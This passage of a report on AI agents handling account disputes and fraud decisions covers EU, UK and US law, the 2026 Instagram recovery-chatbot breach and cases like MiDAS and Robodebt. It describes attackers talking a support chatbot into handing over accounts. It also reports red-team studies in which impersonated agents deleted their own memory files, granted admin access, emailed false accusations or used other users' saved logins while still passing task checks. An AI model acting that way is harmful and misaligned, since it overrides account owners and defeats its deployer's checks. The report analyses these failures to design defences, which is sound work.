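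An older EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, covers firms that sell to consumers through a platform, which may include a shop on social media. The platform has to give reasons when it restricts a firm's products, and usually 30 days' notice before it ends the service altogether. Unlike the Digital Services Act, this law doesn't require the dispute to be about content. But it is written as if the business user's identity were known, and the shop's dispute is about who that user is. The Council of the EU notes in its draft that the Digital Omnibus would repeal provisions of the regulation.

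### The EU AI Act's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed by use in Annex III. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is running. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias and disregard the output. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) explain in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that the oversight duty grows with the system's autonomy, and that an agent that no human has the power to stop does not meet it.

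Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in it and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so a deployer can't avoid it by having a human sign the decision.

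All this depends on whether the use is on the list.

| Dispute | On the high-risk list? |
| --- | --- |
| Unemployment benefit or other essential public assistance | Yes, including decisions to reduce, revoke or reclaim it |
| Whether someone is creditworthy | Yes |
| Deactivating a driver | Probably, under the entry on ending work relationships |
| Suspected financial fraud | No, the entry on credit excludes fraud detection |
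| A claim for storm-spoiled food | No, the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Who controls a social media account | Probably not |

The exclusion for fraud applies only to the entry on credit, and the entry on public benefits has no equivalent. So a European agency that used something like Michigan's fraud detector to take benefits away would probably be running a high-risk system.

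For the shop, the entry on justice is the closest. It covers AI that helps courts to research facts and law and apply the law to facts, and similar uses of AI in alternative dispute resolution. An arbitration service that used an AI arbitrator in the EU would be a clear candidate. The platform is probably just applying its own terms to its own customers, which companies did long before anyone called it dispute resolution. One could argue that it is also resolving a dispute between two people. The partner would have difficulty persuading a court of that, though no ruling yet settles the point.

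The main duties have not started, even for the uses on the list. They were due in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament approved the amendment in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it relies on their definition of high-risk, so people probably can't use it before then either. A smaller duty has applied to every chat agent since August 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

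### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* loosened its rules on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into UK statute a test that EU regulators had put in guidance. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, a deployer has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

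The bigger change is that UK deployers no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. They can rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Deployers must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK therefore permits most automated decisions, subject to these safeguards, and the Commission wanted to move the EU in roughly the same direction.

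### The United States

No federal statute gives Americans a general right against automated decisions. Instead, rules cover particular sectors, such as the error-resolution rules for bank payments, and some of the strictest apply to credit. Regulation B, which implements the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, requires that the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", whether a person or an agent made the decision.

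Guda and colleagues found it hard to give accurate reasons for decisions when they used agents to check applicants' identities for a consumer credit product. One agent fetched documents, another reasoned about them and a third combined the results, so nobody could give an accurate reason without knowing what each document had contributed. None of the agent frameworks produced a suitable record without extra software. The federal consumer finance regulator had warned lenders in 2023 against using generic reasons for AI decisions. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the underlying regulation remains in force. In April 2026, US bank supervisors left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on managing models, calling the technology new and rapidly evolving.

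Some duties come from state law. California's privacy regulator has made rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This is the most concrete of the tests for human involvement, and deployers elsewhere could sensibly use it as a checklist.

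Under California's rules, a business must give notice beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its result, and let people opt out. The business can skip the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules cover only "significant" decisions, meaning decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. They also bind only businesses above certain sizes, so public agencies and small firms are exempt.

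Colorado passed a wider AI law in 2024, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and essential government services. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The person can correct wrong data and can ask for human review to the extent commercially reasonable. Because "materially influence" includes tools that only advise a human, this law covers some agents that fall outside California's rules.

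### What the former partner can demand

Suppose the platform's agent restores the founder's email address without human involvement, and the former partner objects. Where the partner lives mostly determines what they can demand.

| Where the partner lives | Rights under the laws on automated decisions |
| --- | --- |
| An EU country | If the loss is significant for them personally: an explanation, a human, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the result |
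| The UK | Much the same, and the platform must tell them about the decision |
| California | None, because control of a social media account is not a listed decision |
| Colorado | None, for the same reason |
| Most other US states | None |

If a competent employee had studied the case and decided it, the first two rows would also be empty. The partner would then have the platform's terms, ordinary contract and consumer law, and a general right to see their own personal data. The founder would be in the same position if the agent refused to restore the address. A refusal can affect someone as seriously as a transfer, although the platform's software may record it only as a closed support ticket.

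Even in the EU and the UK, the partner has no clear right to be heard before losing the account. None of these laws expressly requires the platform to warn an absent party that someone else has claimed their account, or to show them what the claimant said. Legislators wrote most of these rules for a person dealing with an organisation, such as a borrower with a bank. When two users are in conflict, the rules can protect each of them against the platform, but they contain very little about how to be fair between the two.

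There is a reasonable argument for leaving this to the platforms. Account disputes are numerous and often urgent, and if the law required a hearing before the current holder lost an account, thieves would get one too. Other companies can also compete by offering better support, though that matters less to a shop whose customers are all on one platform. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, objects more broadly that large platforms exercise a kind of public authority that no public gave them. He accepts that appeals and court-like bodies, such as Meta's Oversight Board, can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but he doesn't think they can justify the company having that power.

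For now, a platform that wants both people heard before it acts has to promise this in its terms of service. Contract and consumer law would then give the promise some legal force.

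## Checking who someone is before changing an account

Before a platform hears both the founder and the former partner, it has to verify their identities. In the spring of 2026, an Instagram account recovery tool failed to do this.

### The Instagram breach

Meta launched its AI support assistant worldwide in March 2026 and advertised that it could reset passwords, at first on Facebook and later on Instagram. The tool behind the breach, which Meta calls High Touch Support, let people locked out of Instagram ask for a password reset link by giving an email address. The system should have refused if that address differed from the one on the account. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, a bug stopped this check from working properly, and the system sent links to addresses that had no connection with the account, so a stranger could choose a new password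 for it.

The new password alone let an attacker into an account only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to a phone. Krebs on Security (2026) judged that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack.

According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. The true number may be lower, as SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains. Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication that someone had reset through the tool and an intruder had probably entered, but the owners may have made some of those resets. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*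 (2026) cites internal Meta documents showing about 34,000 affected accounts, of which intruders breached 20,000. According to a correction in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), attackers also reset passwords on accounts with two-factor authentication. Those resets may explain much of the difference between the two totals.

The hackers posted political messages from the Obama White House's dormant page and a senior Space Force official's account. They also took or changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. Short usernames are valuable, and the hackers estimated that the ones they took could be resold for over half a million dollars.

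Meta wrote that it switched the tool off on the day it identified the attacks, cancelled the reset links already sent, and made everyone with an affected account authenticate again. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. Isaac and Tan found that Meta had decided internally to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and leave its other AI products on. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, takeovers reportedly continued after Meta announced that it had fixed the problem.

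### Did the agent fail?

Meta blamed the bug, which it said was in a separate part of the code, and wrote that the agent "worked properly and functioned as intended." Most of the press gave a different account. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* reported that attackers talked the chatbot into handing over accounts. Security experts classed this as prompt injection, feeding a model text that makes it act against its deployer's wishes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection because the attackers had needed no trick. In his view, Meta's mistake was to let a chatbot bypass the whole recovery process.

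These explanations are compatible. The agent accepted an address it had no reason to trust, and the software that should have refused the address did not. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, quotes Meta's explanation but still describes the chatbot as tricked.

The two explanations suggest different repairs. If Meta's is right, a deployer should fix the check and test it, and needn't worry much about how easily the model is persuaded. The press's explanation implies that the deployer should train the model to resist persuasion or remove its power to change accounts. Training alone is unlikely to be enough at present, given how often the models in Pai and Xian's fraud test mishandled an attempt. A working email check would have stopped the Instagram attackers however persuasive they were, so Meta's repair is more important even if the press is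 right about the cause.

But Meta's explanation understates the company's responsibility. If the agent worked as intended, Meta meant to let it start password resets for strangers, with only a single check elsewhere protecting the account's owner. Nobody at Meta noticed for six weeks that the check wasn't working. An automated test that submitted an unfamiliar address and checked for a refusal would probably have caught the failure on the first day.

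### Identity, entitlement and stage

An agent that changes accounts has to answer three questions, and the answer to one is often mistaken for the answer to another.

| Question | In the shop's dispute | What can answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this person who they say they are? | Is the writer really the founder? | A login, or a code sent to a phone registered long ago |
| Do they have the right to control this account? | Did the founder agree to the transfer? | A contract, business records, messages between the two |
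| Is the process at the stage they claim? | Has the platform already approved a change? | The platform's own case record |

The second question is about the right to control an account, because a thief with the password also controls it in practice. The third question arises when someone writes that they have already passed the identity check, or that a colleague of the agent's approved the request yesterday. The agent can't tell from the conversation whether this is true.

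An agent that catches an impostor in one channel can still accept the same person in another. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts, long-term memory and control of a computer. One researcher changed their display name on Discord, a chat service, to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent already knew the researcher, it noticed that their permanent user ID had not changed and refused to accept them as the owner. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicion. This time the agent accepted the name, deleted the files holding its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access.

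Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before this attempt worked. One of the team later used the same method to make the agent email its whole contact list a false accusation against a named person. So the attack can be repeated, but there are too few cases to estimate how often it would work. It still matters for support desks, where a person refused in one chat can open another. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. A platform should also attach warnings to the account so that they carry over into every new conversation.

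### A valid password for the wrong person

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that already have a working password for someone else's account. The agents served simulated users of shopping, email and payment apps, and stored notes from earlier sessions in memory. An agent that saves Alice's password while helping her may find it later while helping Bob.

When all 99 users shared one memory, searching it returned another person's login for 85% of the apps that a task required. The agents rarely used these logins. One model used them in 0 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on how the notes were worded, and another used them in 0 of 30.

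In a much harder test, the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with another person's and listed it among the user's own records, under a heading that said the agent could log in directly. Each of the seven models used the wrong person's login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed that person's account in 4 to 15. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, so the problem isn't limited to old ones. But the heading encouraged the mistake, and the agents had no way to ask the user. When the user's own login was also listed, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for one model and from 31 to 0 for another. The high figures are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in real systems.

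Writing the owner's name into each note ("Earlier session for Alice", for example) worked best. In otherwise identical pairs of runs, this cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305. A general instruction to use only the requester's own logins did much less, reducing misuse from 31 to 13 of 35 runs for DeepSeek's model and only from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Names in notes are only as reliable as the person who wrote them. When So and colleagues falsely labelled every login as the requester's, the two models they tested used the wrong person's login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs, and in about 30 with a different layout. When they added an unverified claim that pointed to another named user's account, the models acted in that account in 9 and 8 of 10 runs. An honest support agent could be misled in the same way if a claimant writes that the former partner gave them permission.

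A deployer could also miss the problem if it only checks whether tasks succeed. In twenty-nine runs, the agent used another person's login and still passed the official test. In one of these, it bought the right earbuds with someone else's saved card and passed all nine checks.

### Moving the decision out of the conversation

All these failures have something in common: the agent worked out whose account it was dealing with from text in front of it. A deployer can take that job away from the model with an action gate, the fixed software check introduced earlier. For a password reset, it could work like this:

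1. The agent asks for a reset and supplies only the account's ID. The tool has no field for an email address, so the agent cannot pass one on.
2. The software looks up who has logged in, and how, from the login system. Whatever the person typed about being verified makes no difference.
3. It looks up the contact address, and checks whether anyone has changed it recently.
4. It checks the case record for an open dispute or an earlier refusal.
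5. If everything passes, it sends the link to the address it found and records what it did. Otherwise it refuses, and the agent can only explain the refusal or pass the case on.

Removing the address field from the password-reset tool is safer than letting the agent supply an address and comparing it with the one on file. A comparison can fail silently, as Instagram's did. It also offers no protection if the agent can change the address on file first. In press descriptions of the attack, the assistant added a new address to the account, which then became the one on file. Changing a contact address therefore needs its own check, at least as strict as the one for resetting a password.

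This gate makes the process less flexible. It will block someone who has lost access to their old email, even though they have a good reason to give a new one. A gate also can't establish whether the founder agreed to a transfer, because no field in the platform's database records that. It can only prevent the agent from acting as if the question were settled.

### Checking through a second channel

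If the platform emails a code to an address the claimant has just supplied, and the claimant reads it back, this shows only that the claimant can read mail at that address. This kind of check is circular because the evidence comes from the person being tested. A useful check has to go through a channel that the claimant did not choose during the conversation and that the disputed event did not affect.

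That is hard in the shop's case, because the dispute is about a change of address. A code sent to the new address will reach the former partner, or whoever made the change, and a code sent to the old one will reach the founder, so each would pass a check through their own address. The platform could look for something older than the dispute, such as a phone that has logged in for two years or the card that pays for the shop's advertising. But both of them may have used that phone and card when they ran the shop together. Independent channels are good at excluding strangers but much worse at choosing between two people who both had legitimate access.

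A simple precaution is to send a warning to the existing contact address, and to any address replaced in the last few weeks, before a change takes effect. If a stranger is trying to take over the account, the true owner then has time to object. If the thief already holds the account, the warning can still reach the owner at the older address. Reuters reported that Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, wrote on X that she had received several reset requests and that someone had changed her password without her knowledge. Such messages do little good unless the recipient can stop the change by replying.

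### Waiting periods and holds

A waiting period gives the account holder time to respond to a warning. The platform notifies the holder of the change and makes it a few days later unless the holder objects. Most honest users will find the delay annoying, and the total burden on users can be surprisingly large.

In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, 930 owners and 20 impostors pass an identity check. If everyone then waits three days, and 80% of the people under attack see the warning in time, the wait prevents 16 takeovers. The 930 owners together lose 2,790 days of access, or about 174 days for each takeover prevented. At $50 a day, that is about $8,700 for each takeover prevented, about ten times the expected loss of $850 from a wrongful transfer.

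The platform could instead delay only the requests that involve both a new address and an unfamiliar device. If these came from 60 owners and 15 impostors, the delay would prevent 12 takeovers. Owners would wait a total of 15 days for each takeover prevented, valued at $750, which makes the delay just worth it. It would be more worthwhile for accounts that are hard to recover, or for shops that can keep selling while the owner is locked out.

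Waiting also helps a thief who already controls the account. The platform can place a temporary hold on the account so that nobody can do things that are hard to undo. For the shop, the hold could block payments out, deletion of posts, and changes to the email address, password and username, while still letting customers buy. If the current holder starts advertising a fake investment scheme, the platform can extend the hold to new posts.

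A hold cannot undo the harm once an intruder has read someone's private messages, and direct messages were among the data that intruders could have reached on Instagram. A platform that relies on reversing bad transfers should therefore hide old messages from whoever has just recovered an account until the waiting period ends.

Holds can also be abused. If an accusation alone were enough to impose one, a competitor could freeze the shop's account the week before Christmas. The platform can limit this by requiring some evidence before it imposes a hold, such as proof that the claimant once had access, and by giving each hold an expiry date that applies unless someone renews it.

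### Owners who fail the checks

All the measures so far make it harder for rightful owners to recover an account when they have lost the proof the platform asks for. A phone often holds the two-factor codes, receives the text messages and is logged in to the email account, so someone who loses their phone can lose access to all three at once. To the platform, they will then look much like a thief, because they are using a new device, have no codes and are asking to change the contact details.

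Account owners can also be locked out without having lost anything. NAAG's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call On Meta* (2024) reports that 41 attorneys general wrote to Meta in March 2024 about hijackers who changed passwords and locked out the rightful owners. Once a hijacker controls the address on file, a rule that trusts only that address helps the hijacker. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that people whose accounts were stolen in the 2026 attacks complained that they could not reach a human.

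Meta built its recovery agent partly for people in this position. After the breach, Meta again cited the 30% rise in recoveries of hacked accounts. Some of the owners would presumably have lost their accounts without the agent, so shutting such agents down would also harm people.

The best-known rules on recovery come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4, reached their final form in 2025. They are written for federal agencies' online services, and do not bind Meta, but many private firms follow them. NIST allows four routes back into an account:

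- a saved recovery code, which the user printed or wrote down earlier;
- a code sent to a postal address, email address or phone number that the service has already validated;
- a code sent to a recovery contact, someone the user chose in advance;
- a repeat of the identity check that the user passed when they enrolled.

One of these is enough for an account that needs only a password. For an account with two-factor authentication, the user must present two codes obtained by different routes, present one code together with a login factor they still have, or repeat the identity check. Codes sent by email expire within 24 hours, and codes sent to a phone expire within 10 minutes. The service must notify the user of every recovery.

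Under these rules, an agent could not have sent a recovery code to an address that a stranger had just supplied, because the service would not have validated that address for the account. The person with the phone in the lake could also recover their account if they saved a printed code and can open their email on another computer. If they saved nothing and named no contact, only the identity check remains. That works at a tax office, which checked their documents at the start. Most social media accounts have no earlier check to repeat, so a passport can prove that the holder is Maria Rossi but not that she is the person who opened the account.

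So a platform has to do much of the work of account recovery in advance, by getting people to save a code or name a contact when they turn on two-factor authentication. For the many who won't, it can offer a slower review by a trained employee, who considers weaker evidence together, such as old passwords, receipts for advertisements, the dates of early posts and perhaps a photograph that matches the account's own. None of this evidence is conclusive, and people close to the owner may have some of it, so the platform should also send a warning to every known address, impose a waiting period and a hold, and let the owner keep adding evidence after a first refusal.

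## Deciding whether something was fraud

Identity checks can confirm that the founder and the former partner are who they say they are, but not whether the change of recovery email was fraud. To investigate that, many deployers start with a detector, software that scores each claim or account change for risk and flags those that score highest. When fraud is rare, even a good detector is wrong about most of the people it flags.

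### What a flag is worth

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 3% of the honest ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,870 | 96,130 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 3,870 flagged claims, or 23%, are fraudulent. Someone who hears that the detector clears 97% of honest claims could easily assume that a flagged claim is 97% likely to be fraudulent. That confuses the share of honest claims that are flagged, which is 3%, with the share of flagged claims that are honest, which is 77%.

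The same sum is easier to reuse as odds. Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. A fraudulent claim is 30 times as likely as an honest one to get a flag (90% ÷ 3%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 30:

(1 : 99) × 30 = 30 : 99, or 23%

If 10% of claims were fraudulent, about 77% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A vendor's accuracy figures therefore mean little until the deployer knows roughly how common fraud is among its own claims. During the pandemic, when fraud was unusually common, California's unemployment agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a vendor's tool had flagged. According to Ho and colleagues, 600,000 of them were legitimate.

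A fraud detector's flag is useful for choosing which files to open, because investigators will find fraud in flagged files 23 times as often as in files picked at random. But a flag can't serve as the finding of fraud. *From Data to Wisdom* (Eduardo, 2026) treats predicting a risk, judging how reliable the prediction is, and deciding what action it justifies as separate steps, and a detector does only the first. A flag also gives the accused person nothing specific to answer.

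To raise the probability of guilt from 23% to 95%, an investigator needs evidence that is about 63 times as likely if the person is guilty as if they are honest. The evidence also has to be new. If an agent sees the flag, opens the wage records that triggered it and notes that they look suspicious, it has counted the same evidence twice. A missing reply to a questionnaire adds very little. If 60% of guilty people and 40% of honest people don't reply, it raises the probability of guilt only from 23% to 31%.

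### Michigan treated silence as intent

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency made fraud findings with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified her case as fraud.

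The opinion in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* sets out what usually followed a mismatch:

1. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper.
2. If no answer came, it recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional.
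3. It demanded the overpaid money and a penalty of two to four times as much.
4. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, it took their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to determine it. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013, and the questionnaire appeared in her online account the following May. She didn't answer it. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, which was careless but might be expected of someone who no longer claimed benefits.

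The 93% error rate usually quoted for MiDAS comes from an early, partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That review covered more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results. The state reversed 85% of 40,195 computer-only findings and 44% of 22,589 findings in which an investigator had taken part, or about 44,000 wrongful findings of fraud in total. In most of the reversed cases, the state had overpaid the person, but the person had not meant to deceive anyone.

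Adding a person does not necessarily fix such a system, as the 44% shows. Michigan's staff could also make findings, but they applied the same decision rules as the software. In one case, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings, although the log showed the computer moving the case through its last stages within seconds, outside office hours. Halfway through the review of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traced 72% of the reversals to quarterly wages that the agency had averaged.

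Very little of this came to light through appeals, which resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, while 62,784 went unappealed. Lawsuits, a critical state audit and pressure from a member of Congress exposed the problem. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

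The state said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. It also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over seized wages and tax refunds (State of Michigan, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022), and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. The settlement covered about 3,000 people according to Carr (*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), but over 8,000 according to Ho and colleagues. The agency's supervisors did not have to pay anything themselves, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that they had broken no clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

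### Australia made recipients do the investigating

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for social security overpayments. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a year or a whole period of employment. The scheme divided these totals evenly among the fortnights.

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose the job, then claim benefits for the other half and truthfully report no income. Their A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would have treated them as failing to declare A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a professor, warned of this error in 2017 and later studied the scheme's data for the public inquiry. He told ANU Reporter that he remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that" (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt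 debts*).

The difference between the two figures was a fair reason to ask a question. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and used legal powers to get records from employers. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how the department then left this work to recipients, telling them to explain the difference themselves. If they couldn't, it raised a debt automatically and could add a 10% penalty. Some had to prove what they had earned five years earlier, though nobody had given them a reason to keep their payslips. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have requested or compelled the same documents.

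The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In 2014, government lawyers doubted that the scheme's use of income averaging was lawful. The results of a pilot implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging, but the department kept using it on everyone else. The scheme ended only in November 2019, the month a class action began.

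The government refunded about A$746 million, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million under a first settlement. Documents from the public inquiry then suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to SBS. Most of those who choose a fixed payment will get A$1,000 or A$1,750. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the fixed payments will run from October 2026 to March 2027 and individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028.

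### The Netherlands punished small gaps like large frauds

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance to parents, who cover part of the cost themselves. For years, a parent who couldn't prove they had paid their full share had to return the whole year's benefit. Someone who received €10,000 and had no receipts for €500 of their own contribution would owe €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

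The authority also used a risk model to choose which applications its officials should check, and the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received high-risk files without being told why the model had picked them. They could look for gaps in a file, but they couldn't judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. Under the all-or-nothing rule, almost any gap they found could ruin a family financially.

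The process behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal lacked a proportionality step, in which officials would decide how serious a mistake was before deciding its consequences. Several journalists, the national ombudsman and a lawyer for parents at an Eindhoven childminding agency uncovered the scandal over some years. A parliamentary committee called its December 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

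### British courts presumed that the computer was right

From 1999 the UK Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in branches run by sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster, repeatedly called its helpline about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and in 2007 a judge held that Castleton, who had no lawyer, had to show that the accounts were wrong. He lost, had to pay £321,000 in costs and went bankrupt.

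Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters didn't get the means they needed to test the Horizon evidence against them, and they could hardly show that the system was faulty, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its faults.

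More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, many of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself. The truth came out mainly because 555 sub-postmasters sued together. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. By June 2025 the government had paid just over £1 billion to more than 7,300 people.

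### Which lessons apply to an LLM agent

None of the four systems used an LLM. The judge in Cahoo's case wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt's central step was dividing one number by another. The four are also among the most notorious failures, so they show how such systems go wrong but not how often.

Much of the harm came from rules that an LLM agent could follow just as well. If an agency's policy is to treat no reply as fraud, a more capable agent will only apply that policy more reliably. The same is true of a policy of reclaiming everything, or of requiring people to prove what they earned five years ago.

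Other lessons from MiDAS need adjusting for LLM agents. Unlike MiDAS, an agent could read Martin's explanation that she had divided her pay in two, and see that her figures might well agree with her employer's over each fortnight. But it could also invent a motive, which MiDAS couldn't. An agent that has to decide whether someone meant to deceive can write a persuasive paragraph for either answer from the same two numbers, and a reviewer may find that paragraph harder to reject than a bare code.

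Anyone who saw Robodebt's formula could find the fault in it. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) therefore recommended giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. Publishing an LLM agent's instructions would help less, because they don't fully determine what it does. Experts would also have to test the agent on sample cases.

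The Post Office Horizon case may be the closest parallel. An agent usually sees the deployer's records through the deployer's tools, and will treat them as true unless something prompts it to doubt them. If the founder says the platform's log is wrong, the agent needs a way to check whether the log has had faults, or at least to pass the question to someone who can.

### Regulation E returns the money first

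US law has a long-standing procedure for disputed payments that avoids most of these mistakes. The *Electronic Fund Transfer Act* of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. Suppose that $900 leaves the founder's personal account and the founder tells the bank that they never approved it. The procedure, in section 1005.11 of the regulation, runs roughly as follows:

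1. The founder has 60 days from the statement that shows the payment to report it.
2. The bank must investigate promptly and reach a decision within 10 business days.
3. If it needs longer, it can take up to 45 days in total, provided that it credits the money to the account within the first 10 business days and lets the founder use it. It may hold back $50 if it has reason to believe that the payment was unauthorised. For some payments, including purchases with a debit card, the limit is 90 days.
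4. If it finds an error, it must correct it within one business day.
5. If it finds none, it must send a written explanation within three business days of finishing and say that the founder can ask for the documents it relied on. It can then take the credit back.

The credit in step 3, called provisional credit, makes the bank, not the customer, bear the cost of a slow investigation. Robodebt did the opposite, since the department could collect while people were still looking for payslips. The Royal Commission later recommended that, where the law allows, the agency not collect a debt while someone is disputing it.

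If the dispute reaches court, the bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment. This makes sense because the bank holds the records of how the payment was made, and a customer can't easily prove that they didn't do something. A bank that fails to give the credit in time and doesn't investigate in good faith can owe three times the customer's losses.

Dishonest customers can spend the provisional credit and disappear, and banks presumably recover some of that cost from everyone else. The procedure also has a large gap, because a payment counts as unauthorised only if someone else made it without permission. Customers are usually not protected if a fraudster persuades them to send the money themselves. And if the founder once gave the former partner a debit card, the partner's payments count as authorised until the founder tells the bank to stop accepting them. This rule gives the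 bank a clear answer to a question about two people's private dealings, though it may seem harsh. A platform could adopt the same rule by letting an account's owner formally withdraw another person's access.

Small omissions can defeat the protection. A bank doesn't have to give provisional credit if it asks for written confirmation of a phone report and doesn't get it within 10 business days. If the agent in Yu and colleagues' cash-machine task didn't mention the written confirmation, a real customer might wait weeks without the money.

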